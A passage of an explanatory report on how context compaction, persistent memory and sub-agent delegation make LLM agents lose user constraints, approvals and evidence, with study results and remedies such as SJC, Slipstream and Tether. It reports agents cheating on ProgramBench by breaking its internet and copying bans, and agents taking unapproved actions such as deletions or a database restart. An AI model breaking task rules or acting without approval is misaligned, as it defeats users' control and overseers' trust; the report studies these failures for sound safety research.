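But compaction explains only part of the missing 0.72. When the model had the full Hermes history with the constraint at the beginning, it complied only 65.1% of the time, which gives about 0.36 in the same formula. The constraint had therefore lost most of its effect through distance alone. Two other models complied less often with the full history than with a summary. Qwen3-30B-A3B complied 45.7% of the time with the full history and 59.8% with the summary, which supports the providers' argument that models use very long contexts badly.

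However, multiple-choice questions may understate the damage to an agent that can act. The researchers repeated the test on six of the constraints, letting gpt-oss-120b write freely and call tools. The model complied in 73.4% of cases with the full history, 31.8% after compaction and 99.7% when they restated the constraint. These figures exclude cases that the judge could not decide. In this setting, compaction accounted for most of the drop from 99.7% to 31.8%.

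### Storing constraints outside the summary

Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the Anthropic prompt telling the summarizer to keep the user's constraints, and tested it on WildChat. The share of constraints that survived rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so most were still lost.

Their alternative uses a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, instead of the summarizer to preserve the user's constraints. After every user message, the model looks for instructions that should apply for the rest of the session. It also reads the agent's previous message to interpret phrases such as "do that going forward". It rewrites each constraint as one sentence, attaches a short quotation from the user and adds both to a separate list. After compaction, the scaffold appends this list to the summary.

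The extractor caught 90.3% to 95.1% of the constraints, depending on the source of the histories. Compliance in the multiple-choice tests rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The extractor did worst on constraints about actions, the kind Yue gave, but still caught 88.2% of them.

The extractor works so well partly because it reads one message at a time and doesn't have to find a constraint among 100,000 tokens of other text. But it reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule that the agent found in a company policy file. The procedure adds new constraints and skips duplicates, so a rule that the user has withdrawn might also stay on the list. The list also helps investigators, because the quotation links each rule to the user's own words.

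### Task scores hold up while rules disappear

CONPACT mostly tests small or older models on histories that other systems produced. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports on newer models that worked for hours and compacted their own histories. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on three benchmarks in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold for coding agents. In PaperBench, an agent reproduces a machine-learning paper from scratch. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program that it can run but whose code it cannot see. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to improve a small language model.

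Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same whether compaction started at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold but about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Gemini rarely filled enough of its context to compact, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of compaction.

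The researchers also compared five strategies at the 160,000-token threshold. In the default, the agent's own model wrote the summary. The other four also cleared old tool outputs, saved the full history to a file first, removed older reasoning before summarizing, or had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary. None clearly beat the default. Removing reasoning or using the smaller model lowered some models' PaperBench scores by up to 20 percentage points and made no difference to others.

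Saving the full history to a file and including the file's location in the summary showed no sign of a benefit on PaperBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored close to their default results, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The test used only three papers with two runs of each, so the fall may be partly chance.

The stable scores make sense for tasks of this kind, because the goal never changes and the agent can reread its work on disk. But the agent must also follow ProgramBench's rules, which prohibit copying the original program, using the internet, and submitting anything other than an original implementation. These rules appear once, in the first user message, and OpenCode's summary replaces that message along with the rest of the history.

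Although the summarization prompt specified "constraints, or preferences that should persist", the first summary of a run omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules. The average rose to 1.93 by the tenth compaction and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the summaries, and a researcher checked 110 of them without seeing its verdicts. When they disagreed, Sonnet had usually counted a missing rule as present, so the true losses are probably a little higher.

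### Do losses grow with each compaction?

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* attributes the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 to a steady loss of rules within each run, as each summary builds on the last. But the models that lost the most rules also compacted most often, so the rise may partly reflect differences between models. The last column of the table gives averages across all three benchmarks.

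| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three | Compactions per run at the 160,000-token threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% | 27.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% | 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% | 4.9 |

All three models contribute to the average for the first compaction, but few runs of Claude Opus 4.6 reach the twentieth. The average would therefore rise even if no model's summaries got worse. If every model always omitted its overall average number of rules, an equal mix of the three would average 1.67 missing rules, and GPT-5.3-Codex alone would average 2.73, close to the 2.65 observed at the thirtieth compaction.

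Some of the rise is probably real, because the starting value of 0.92 is too low for the mix of models to explain all of it. If each model's rate had been constant, Claude Opus 4.6 would have had to account for at least two thirds of the first compactions to produce that value, which seems unlikely because the GPT models compacted too. But the pooled curve still exaggerates how quickly a typical run loses its rules.

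In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) avoided this problem by using the same compactor throughout. They repeatedly compacted 20 agent configurations (files of standing instructions and background facts) using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After one round, 53% of the safety rules survived, and after five rounds, 10% did.

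Loss therefore compounds even when the model stays the same. If each round had kept 53% of the remaining rules, only about 4% would have survived five rounds. The actual figure implies that later rounds kept about 66% on average, so rules that survived the first summary were somewhat more likely to survive later ones. These texts were configuration files, not the history of a working agent, so the exact rates may not apply to a real session.

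### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

Because benchmark runs have no user who changes the instructions along the way, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* also studied 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions with Claude Code. One language model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and a judge model checked whether the next summary kept them. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints according to this judge, and about 75% according to a judge model from a different company.

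Summaries dropped only 6.2% of feature requirements, such as a request for a particular button, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of scope exclusions, which tell the agent what to leave alone. Unlike a finished feature, an instruction such as "don't touch the login page" leaves no trace in the code. CONPACT shows a similar pattern, with instructions about how to work surviving least often on average.

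The tests behind the 17% and 81% survival rates differ in several ways, which may explain the gap. Wang and colleagues also ran SWE-Natural, a test that falls between the two. It uses 126 real constraints from GitHub issues (requests and bug reports for software projects). Each constraint appears in the unbroken history of one agent's work on the issue.

| | CONPACT's main tests | SWE-Natural | SWE-chat |
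|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints that survived | 17% on average | 0.8% to 28.6%, depending on the compactor | 81% |
| Who wrote the constraints | The researchers | People reporting software issues | Users during their sessions |
| Histories | Mostly joined from separate conversations or runs | Single agent runs | Real sessions |
| Compactors | Four settings with open models, two with GPT-5.4-mini and two without summaries | The same, without GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Code |

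Artificial constraints and joined histories can't explain the whole gap, because SWE-Natural has neither and its best compactor still kept only 28.6%. Feature requirements explain a little of it, because they make up more than a third of the SWE-chat constraints, whereas CONPACT's main tests exclude anything that is part of the task. Without them, SWE-chat's survival rate would be about 74%. The judges also had different standards. In SWE-chat a summary passed if it "clearly implies" a constraint, while Wang and colleagues told their judge to be strict about whether it was present.

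The compactor most likely explains the rest. GPT-5.4-mini's results show how much a stronger model and a better prompt can help, and Claude Code's users were probably running even stronger models. No study has tested both sets of compactors on the same constraints and histories, so this is a guess. For a coding session with a current commercial agent, 81% is the better starting estimate, but for an instruction about what the agent must not do, a loss rate of about one in three is more realistic.

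### Did missing rules lead to cheating?

On ProgramBench, summaries lose the anti-cheating rules, and agents sometimes cheat. The main text of *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* rejects the idea that losing the rules causes the cheating, because the cheating began before the first compaction. It adds that cheating may instead cause the omission, since an agent in the middle of breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it.

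The detailed appendix results support the claim about timing for only one model. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 cheating runs, often within about the first 30 steps of a 1,400-step run, so compaction can't have caused those violations. But GPT-5.4 broke a rule before compaction in only 1 of its 11 cheating runs, and GPT-5.3-Codex in none of its 10. Those two models mostly started cheating after a summary that had dropped the relevant rule.

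That timing is weak evidence against compaction, because the GPT models' summaries dropped most of the rules anyway. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted about 91% of the rules overall. The latest summary had dropped the broken rule in six of its nine cheating runs with a clear verdict, which is, if anything, fewer than expected by chance.

A better test compares how often agents broke a rule after a summary that omitted it and after one that kept it. In runs where the agent had not cheated before its first compaction, agents broke an omitted rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a kept rule in 3 of 1,040 cases (0.3%). The first rate is twice the second, but with so few violations the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.33). All 26 violations broke the ban on using the internet. In SWE-chat, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of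 137 preserved ones (19%), which could also be chance (p = 0.28).

These results are compatible with Chen's experiment. Chen asked for the forbidden action soon after compaction, so a missing rule mattered immediately. In ProgramBench, an agent could go through several compactions without any reason to use the internet. In SWE-chat, half of the constraints that summaries dropped never became relevant again. A missing rule can cause a violation, as Chen's edited summaries show, but in ordinary work it often has no visible effect.

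An investigator who finds a rule missing from a summary should therefore check whether the agent was already breaking it before that compaction. If it wasn't, the investigator should continue the run several times with the rule restored and several times without it. One continuation of each kind would prove little, because outcomes varied so much between sessions in the inbox experiment.

### Reasoning that later work depended on

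Summaries also replace the agent's earlier reasoning. One of the five strategies in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* removed some of that reasoning before each compaction, keeping only what came from the last ten assistant turns. The summarizer had the messages, tool calls and tool results, but not the older reasoning behind them.

GPT-5.4's average PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not fall. The averages cover only three papers with two runs of each, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the drop is real, the summary normally included something from GPT-5.4's earlier reasoning that helped with later work and that the agent could not fully recover from its messages, commands and files. This might have been the reason for choosing one method over another, or a plan for parts of the paper the agent had not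 started.

The other two models may have put more of their reasons into ordinary messages, or worked them out again when needed. Their later actions may still have depended on earlier reasoning even though their scores were stable, because an agent can reach the same score with different actions. GPT-5.4's lower score doesn't show which piece of reasoning mattered or whether that reasoning was correct.

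For GPT-5.4, the scaffold removed encrypted reasoning items, which users can't read anyway. Someone reading a complete transcript from the user's side therefore has much the same information as the summarizer in this test: every message and command, but not the reasoning that seems to have helped. In an ordinary OpenCode run, the summary may be the only readable trace of that reasoning.

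## How plans and guesses turn into remembered facts

Even when a summary includes the agent's earlier reasoning, it can mislead the model that resumes from it. A guess or a plan may be worded the same way as something the agent observed, and the model can't tell them apart once the original text is gone. The following hypothetical example shows how this could happen to an agent that looks after a company's servers.

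| Source of the text | Before compaction | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a command | The payment job failed at 02:14 with a timeout. | The payment job failed at 02:14 with a timeout. |
| The agent's reasoning | Maybe the database ran out of connections. I should check its log. | The database ran out of connections. |
| The agent's message to the user, who never answered | I could restart the database tonight. | To do: restart the database tonight. |

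The evidence supports only the line about the failed job. The agent never opened the database log, and the user never agreed to a restart. But an agent that resumes from this summary might restart the database, and the restart would seem justified to someone reading the transcript only from the summary onward.

### Prompts that ask for plans

Scaffolds' compaction prompts encourage this mixture. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 of them from the official repositories and documentation of agent systems, and 21 had instructions to include decisions or next steps. The Codex prompt, reprinted in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), lists "key decisions made" and "clear next steps". Agents need this information to continue a task, but the history often doesn't contain a clear next step, so the model writing the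 summary has to work one out. That part of the summary is new reasoning rather than a record of old reasoning.

Some scaffolds add a warning to the summary. Codex introduces the summary as another model's account "of its thinking process", and Hermes, an open-source personal agent, tells its model to treat the summary "as background reference, NOT as active instructions". These warnings cover the whole summary, so they don't help the model distinguish an error message from a guess about what caused the error.

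Min and Chen had GPT-5.6 Luna attempt 90 tasks three times each in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. The model wrote its own summaries using OpenClaw's prompt, and the 667 summaries contained 26,881 entries. Min and Chen then used Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, to classify whether each entry contained information from a tool output or the previous summary. Jev found no such source for 3.4% of exact identifiers, 21.0% of decisions, 67.7% of to-do items and 86.1% of pending user requests.

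The two highest figures overstate the problem. This test doesn't count the user's instruction as a source, because it stays in the context. OpenClaw copies that instruction to the top of the pending requests in every summary, so nearly half of the 1,384 entries under that heading are presumably copies of the task. Jev also tends to miss support that exists. Unsupported entries can also be correct. In a sample of about 300 decisions and to-do items, 90.6% of the unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2% of the supported ones.

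The wrong entries still seem to have done harm. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. Tool outputs supported only 4 of those 29 entries and contradicted 3. The exact share is uncertain because language models did the tracing and nine of the failures came from variants of a single task. The agent might also have misread some of the instructions even without a summary.

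### Removing entries that have no source

Min and Chen test this with source-judged compaction (SJC), a remedy that removes the suspect entries. The scaffold splits each new summary into bullet points and searches the tool outputs for passages relevant to each one. Jev then uses these passages and the previous summary to estimate the probability that each bullet point contains information from them, rather than "only plans, decisions, or readings of the task". The scaffold deletes every bullet point that scores below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged.

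SJC removed 13% to 21% of entries. It kept nearly all identifiers and most decisions, but only 28.5% to 64.9% of to-do items, depending on the model and benchmark, and at most 12.8% of pending requests. The table gives the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts. OfficeBench consists of office tasks with documents, spreadsheets and email.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | OpenClaw summaries | OpenClaw summaries with SJC |
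|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

The AppWorld gains are 15 and 12 tasks out of 168. The OfficeBench gains are only five and two tasks out of 95, which could be chance, and MiniMax-M3's average success rate there fell slightly. The judge cost less than $0.002 per task, and the shorter summaries reduced the agent's total token use by 1.3% to 8.0%.

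Deleting these entries helps even though about nine in ten are correct, probably because the user's instruction stayed in the context, so an agent without the paraphrase went back to the original wording. In one task, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log has a yes or no for each habit, so the agent should have changed meditation to "no". But the summary contained a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line. It failed in two of three runs. When SJC removed the entry, the agent succeeded every time.

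GPT-5.6 Luna failed each of ten AppWorld tasks at least twice with ordinary summaries but solved all ten in every run with SJC. Min and Chen traced only four of those improvements to an unsupported entry.

In a long chat like Yue's, SJC might also delete an approval rule that the summary had kept, because it doesn't count a user's earlier messages as a source. Min and Chen acknowledge that such messages would have to count, but they haven't tested this. They also compacted very early, at 4,096 tokens on AppWorld and 2,048 on OfficeBench, so the benefit in a normal session may be different.

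### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares a summary with what the agent does next, rather than with the past as SJC does. Usually the agent waits for the summary and works from it, so its later behaviour can't reveal what the summary got wrong. Slipstream lets the agent continue from the original context while a model writes the summary in the background. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken an average of 2.1 more steps on web research tasks and 3.7 on coding tasks.

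A judge model then scores the summary on whether it contains the facts those steps used and supports the same plan. If the average score is at least 7 out of 10, the scaffold adopts the summary and adds the new steps after it. Otherwise, the scaffold repairs the summary using the judge's explanation.

In one of the researchers' examples, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file but leave them in another. The summary described the task as removing the function everywhere, so the agent broke the program. With the full history, it would have left the second file alone and started testing. The judge looks for this kind of mismatch between what an agent does after a summary and what it would have done with the full history.

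Slipstream improved accuracy in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and compaction threshold, by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B went from 22.0% to 30.8% on SWE-bench Verified when compaction started at 6,000 tokens. Runs also finished 11% to 40% sooner because the agent didn't have to wait. A version that worked in the background but accepted every summary was about as accurate as ordinary compaction, so the accuracy gain came from the check. Slipstream needs enough capacity to run the agent and the summarizer at the same time. Developers could probably build a similar check on Anthropic's background summaries.

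Chen, Pan and colleagues classify about 90% of compaction failures as omissions, while Min and Chen found that most failures followed an entry in the summary. Both findings can hold because a single failure can fit both descriptions. In one of Min and Chen's cases, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles that the friend had asked for. The summary contained a to-do item to send the movie list but didn't say to send only the requested titles, so the agent sent every title on the list.

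Slipstream can't catch errors that show up late. On coding tasks, 12% of the first visible errors appeared more than three steps after compaction. A missing approval rule might not matter for hours, so it could easily go undetected.

The judge also uses the agent's own next steps as the standard for scoring a summary. In the constructed example, the agent might have restarted the database even with its full history. The judge would then give the summary a high score for supporting the same plan, although nobody had approved the restart.

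### Removing pieces instead of rewriting them

Context Window Lifecycle (CWL), the system in Semenov and Dorofeev's *Beyond Compaction* (2026), shortens an agent's history by fixed rules instead of asking a model to rewrite it. The agent marks the start and end of each piece of work, labels it as exploration or action, and lists the explorations each action relied on. When the context exceeds a limit, CWL removes old material until the context fits. It removes finished actions first, because their effects, such as edited files, are still on disk. It keeps an exploration until every action that relied on it has been removed, and it always keeps the user's messages.

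The removal can't create a false statement, because no model writes anything during it. However, at the end of each exploration the agent writes a description of what it learned, and only that description remains after the removal. If the agent described its guess about the database as a finding, the context would again contain the guess with no sign that the agent never checked it.

In the main test, GPT-5.4 worked through all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a single session of more than 80 million tokens, with a context limit of 80,000 tokens. It solved 68.25% of them on average, compared with 68.40% when each task had its own session. This is good evidence that the long session didn't hurt the agent's performance, but only weak evidence that CWL kept the right material, because the tasks were independent and an agent that forgot every earlier task could have done just as well.

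Semenov and Dorofeev compared CWL with compaction only in a case study of three software projects, with one run of each method per project. The agent completed the work on two of the projects with either method. On the third, the Linux kernel, the compaction summary described a new system call in prose but omitted structural details needed for the next task, so the agent had to look them up again. CWL kept those details, but the agent later got stuck configuring an emulator and needed a person's help. CWL cost 23% less overall.

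The method depends on accurate labels. If the agent forgets to list an exploration, the rules may remove it while the action that relied on it is still in the context. The researchers also saw the agent sometimes rush or repeat its exploration, but couldn't establish that the labelling was the cause.

### How a note reaches a later session

Mistakes can last longer in persistent memory, because an agent may load them in sessions that begin weeks later. Typically, a model reads a conversation and saves whatever seems useful as short statements. In a later session, the scaffold adds either all of these notes or those most relevant to the new request to the context. The model then reads each statement without the conversation it came from.

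A note is easier to judge if it includes its date, its source, a confidence level and whether anything has since replaced it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) gives the example of a shipping address the user provided sixty days ago, with a recorded confidence of 0.72 and nothing to contradict it. Even with these details, whether the agent should check the address again depends on what it is about to ship and how serious a mistake would be.

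According to *Always-On Agents*, the main methods of condensing memories discard information about sources, so an agent can't explain where a fact came from when someone challenges it. A date alone can also mislead. In one test case in *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), an authoritative calendar listed Room B, an outdated note with a newer date listed Room A, and the model followed the note. Agents also sometimes fail to use a correction they have retrieved. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents retrieved the latest value in 55 difficult test episodes but acted on it in only 30 of them.

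Notes may also omit who proposed something and whether anyone agreed to it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, built 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposed a standing arrangement, such as declining sales pitches without asking. The user accepted in one version of the history and moved on without responding in another. The researchers then gave Hermes and another personal agent, OpenJarvis, a situation in which the arrangement would apply, testing each agent with two models.

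The agents saved 22% to 65% of the ignored proposals in memory. They recorded 86% to 100% of the saved proposals as confirmed information or facts about the user. Turning memory on increased the rate at which agents carried out ignored proposals by 4 to 14 percentage points.

Models with the full conversation also did badly, so memory wasn't the only problem. It helped to label each proposal explicitly with whether the user had accepted it. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek-Flash handled both versions of a scenario correctly in 7% of cases when it had just the text of the proposals, and in 73% when it also had the labels.

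The researchers turned this into a tool that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which part of the conversation supports it. The tool checks this record before any consequential action. In tests with a memory system called LangMem, it reduced unauthorized actions from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek-Flash and from 44% to 8% for Qwen3.8-Flash.

Real conversations are harder to label. In a sample from WildChat, users explicitly accepted only 7.3% of assistants' proposals, while 41.3% of the time they carried on in a way that implied acceptance. An agent keeping a ledger would often have to guess what the user meant, or ask.

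### Notes that were true when the agent wrote them

A note can lead to a harmful action without containing a mistake. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested this with simulated histories. In one, a user pastes a document showing that a software library uses a model that depends on a signing key. The agent checks all three, and its memory records that they passed. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions a notice revoking the key, and six sessions after that asks the agent to publish the library. The library would now fail the check, but its note still records a pass and doesn't mention the key.

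The researchers generated 60 sets of such histories, covering software, research data and manufacturing, with 2,903 items for the agent to publish or hold back. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna acted as the agent and wrote the memories. It could check any item but was instructed to reuse what was already established in memory.

Before anything failed, the agent published no failing items. After a failure, it published only 1.2% of the items that had themselves failed, but 62% of those that depended on a failed item. The rate for dependent items rose from 55% at one step from the failure to 71% at three or more steps. The instruction to rely on memory made this worse, but without it the agent still published 40.5% of the dependent items in a smaller set of tests.

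The agent often had no evidence that anything was wrong. When it relied on an outdated pass without checking, and the retrieved notes contained nothing about the failed item, it published 645 of 657 items. More careful reasoning about those notes couldn't have exposed the problem.

The researchers' solution, Tether, records with each test result the items it depended on. Before the agent reads its notes, the software follows these links through the whole memory and marks a pass as unsettled if anything it depended on, directly or indirectly, has failed or has a newer version. With Tether, the agent published 0.3% of the dependent items and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Discarding every earlier pass after any failure was just as safe, but needed 32% more checks than Tether.

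Tether works only if the memory contains the links. When users described the dependencies in a different session from the test results, the agent published 9.4% of the dependent items if the description came first and 22.1% if the test results came first. In those tests, the agent published 1 of 370 dependent items when all the links were present, and 40 of 81 when one was missing.

### Errors that already have a source

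None of these checks can establish that a source is correct. If a tool returns a wrong number, SJC will keep it, and Slipstream will approve a summary that repeats it. SJC also counts the previous summary as a source, so a guess that gets past Jev once can count as supported from then on.

An agent's own files create a similar loophole. Suppose the server agent writes "the database ran out of connections" in a notes file and opens the file an hour later. The sentence comes back as tool output, and SJC would presumably accept it as an observation. Tether has a related weakness, because it can act only on failures that the memory contains. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote the memories, it left out 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing.

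*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how such an error can be saved repeatedly, a process it calls error reproduction. An agent infers a faulty rule from one task and saves it. The agent follows the rule in later tasks, and then a model infers the same rule from the record of those tasks and saves it again. An investigator could find several notes that seem to confirm one another, although they all come from a single guess.

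## What is lost when work passes to a sub-agent and back

An agent can also get a bad premise from another agent. When an orchestrator delegates part of a task, it sends the sub-agent written instructions (the brief) and gets back a short report. Neither agent normally reads everything in the other's context, so instructions and evidence can go missing even without compaction.

### One delegation, step by step

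Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session in Claude Code and gives an illustrative token count for each step. The user writes, "Use a subagent to research session timeout handling, then fix it". The model, acting as the orchestrator, writes a 120-token brief.

The scaffold then opens a new context for the sub-agent, containing a 900-token system prompt, 1,800 tokens of project instructions, 970 tokens for tools and skills, and the brief. The sub-agent reads files totalling 6,100 tokens. Only its final message goes back to the orchestrator, which uses it to write the fix. That message is 420 tokens long, about 7% of the length of the files.

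Much of the other 93% is probably code unrelated to timeouts. But the orchestrator has to rely on the sub-agent's selection of which parts mattered, unless it opens the files itself and uses up the context space it saved by delegating.

The simulation gives the brief as "Research session timeout handling in this codebase," which omits the user's words "then fix it." A sub-agent with only this sentence wouldn't know that someone was about to change the code, and might write a general overview instead of pointing to the faulty line. A 120-token brief has room for more, so a real one might well mention the fix.

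The sub-agent's report is already a summary, and the orchestrator may shorten it again in its reply to the user. Anthropic warns developers about this and says that they have to tell the orchestrator to keep the sub-agent's words if they want them verbatim.

Users don't always know they are relying on a sub-agent, because the orchestrator can decide by itself to delegate. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 does this more readily than earlier models. Claude Code's standard system prompt instructs Opus 5 not to start sub-agents unless someone asks.

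### Handoffs and forks

In a handoff, one agent passes control of the conversation to another. In a customer-service system, for example, a first agent might work out what the customer wants and hand the conversation to a refund agent, which replies to the customer directly. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts a handoff with using an agent as a tool, where a manager calls a specialist for a limited job and stays responsible for the answer.

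According to *Handoffs*, which covers OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, an agent that takes over a conversation sees all of it by default. Developers can filter what the new agent sees, and one ready-made filter removes all tool calls. Suppose the first agent looked up an order, told the customer that it qualified for a refund, and handed the conversation to a refund agent. With this filter, the refund agent would read that statement without the lookup behind it.

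The difference may not appear in the saved session history. According to a comment in OpenAI's code, a filter can change what the next agent receives while leaving that history unchanged. An investigator who reads the history could wrongly conclude that the refund agent had the lookup in its context.

The toolkit version also affects what an agent receives in a handoff. A setting called nested handoff history was on by default in version 0.6.0 and off by default in 0.7.0, according to release notes reproduced in *pypi openai-agents 0.7.0*. To reconstruct what an agent received, an investigator needs the version, the settings and the code of any filter.

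A fork is a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the orchestrator's conversation, so it misses less than other sub-agents do and has the user's instructions in the same form as the orchestrator. According to Anthropic, only the fork's final result comes back, so the orchestrator learns no more than it would from a sub-agent that started without the copy.

| Arrangement | What the new agent receives | What comes back |
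|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sub-agent in Claude Code | The brief, its own system prompt and, for most sub-agents, the project's instruction files | Its final message |
| Fork in Claude Code | The conversation so far | Its final message |
| Sub-agent in OpenAI's multi-agent service | The brief and as much of the conversation as the orchestrator chooses | Its final answer |
| Handoff in OpenAI's toolkit | The whole conversation, unless a filter changes it | Nothing has to come back, because the new agent takes over |

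### What the brief omits

An ordinary Claude Code sub-agent starts without the user's conversation, the files the orchestrator has read, or the orchestrator's saved notes. Anthropic tells developers to include in the brief any file paths, error messages or decisions the sub-agent needs, because the orchestrator passes on nothing else.

Whether a user's rule reaches the sub-agent depends on where the user wrote it. Claude Code loads project instruction files, called CLAUDE.md, into most sub-agents' contexts, so a rule in one of these files usually arrives word for word. If the user typed the rule into the chat, the sub-agent receives it only if the orchestrator includes it in the brief.

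Suppose Yue had given her approval rule to an agent like this, and it had delegated her inbox with the brief "Go through this inbox and clear out old mail." The sub-agent might have deleted mail without waiting for her approval. The result could have looked just like a rule lost in compaction, even though the orchestrator still had the rule in its context.

Explore and Plan, Claude Code's built-in sub-agents for searching code and planning, also skip the CLAUDE.md files. Anthropic argues that most rules don't need to reach them, because the orchestrator still has the files when it reads the results. If a rule must reach the sub-agent, such as "ignore the `vendor/` directory", the user should restate it when asking Claude to delegate.

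This argument works for rules about the final answer, such as its format, because the orchestrator can apply them afterwards, but not for rules about what an agent may do along the way. Explore can't edit files, which limits the damage, but it could still break a rule like CONPACT's against opening files in a confidential folder. By the time the orchestrator checked the report against that rule, the sub-agent would already have read the files.

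Restating a rule doesn't guarantee that the sub-agent receives it in the user's words. Anthropic explains that even when the user picks a sub-agent by name, the message goes to the orchestrator, which writes the brief. "Don't touch the login page" could become "focus on the settings page", which sounds similar but doesn't forbid changes to the login page.

Briefs can also leave out the boundaries of the job. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early version of the company's Research feature, in which a lead agent sent sub-agents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. It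 did not list the user's own wording as a separate item.

Claude Code removes the tool for asking the user questions from every sub-agent except forks, so the others can't ask the user what a vague brief means. Some can message the orchestrator instead, but the rest have to guess or mention the problem in their report. They can still trigger a permission prompt, but that only asks the user to approve a particular action.

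A user's approval can also apply more widely than they expect. According to Anthropic, if the user grants lasting permission when a background sub-agent prompts for it, Claude Code applies that permission to the whole session, including the main conversation. A user might allow a command because it seems harmless in one sub-agent's small task, and the orchestrator could later run it for a different purpose.

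Some rules apply even if the brief omits them, because the scaffold enforces them. A user can block commands such as `git push` in Claude Code's settings, and the block applies to both the orchestrator and its sub-agents. Developers can also have a script check each tool call before it runs. These protections work well for rules that software can check, but a command filter can't enforce an instruction such as "make the smallest change that fixes the bug".

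The risk grows when sub-agents delegate to sub-agents of their own. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of sub-agents below the main conversation, and agents at each layer may write a new brief for the next. Unless forks carry the conversation down, a rule from the main conversation reaches the bottom layer only if all three briefs include it.

### What the report omits

Suppose an orchestrator asks a sub-agent why the payment job in the earlier example failed. The sub-agent finds the timeout and some database errors, but it can't open the database log. It rejects a network fault as the cause because a single connection test succeeded. Then it reports, "The job failed because the database ran out of connections."

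The orchestrator now has a conclusion without the evidence, the doubt or the rejected explanation. It can't tell that the sub-agent never opened the log that could confirm the conclusion. If restarting the database doesn't help, the orchestrator has no reason to consider the network fault, because the sub-agent left it out of the report.

Delegation can make this guess look better supported than it would in a compaction summary. When a sub-agent's report comes back as a tool result, compaction that classifies statements by their source would presumably classify the guess as an observation. The same would happen to a guess the agent reread from its own notes file.

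According to Anthropic, Claude Code adds a header to a sub-agent's report, identifying it as such and warning that any instructions or claims of approval inside it don't carry the user's authority. Claude Code also scans the report for text that imitates its own system messages, and marks the output as partial if the sub-agent reached its turn limit. None of these checks would catch the mistake about the database, because that report is complete and contains no suspicious instructions.

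Sub-agents can also choose weak sources, and the orchestrator may not notice if they report facts without their sources. Human testers found that Anthropic's early research agents tended to choose websites designed to rank well in search engines over more authoritative sources, such as academic PDFs. The company improved the agents' instructions, and the finished system also uses a separate agent to match claims in the research report to passages in the documents.

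The citation agent adds citations after the research is finished, so the passage it cites may not be the one that led a sub-agent to make the claim. A reader can still check whether the cited document supports the claim, so this hardly matters for judging whether the answer is correct. But the citation could point to the wrong origin when someone is tracing how the agent reached the answer.

The orchestrator can sometimes recover missing evidence by questioning the sub-agent. Anthropic says that a resumed sub-agent keeps its full conversation history, including tool calls, results and reasoning. If the orchestrator asks which logs the sub-agent opened, the sub-agent can check its history instead of inferring an answer from the question. But the Explore and Plan sub-agents may finish without giving the orchestrator an ID for resuming them, and a sub-agent that compacted its own context may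 no longer have the details.

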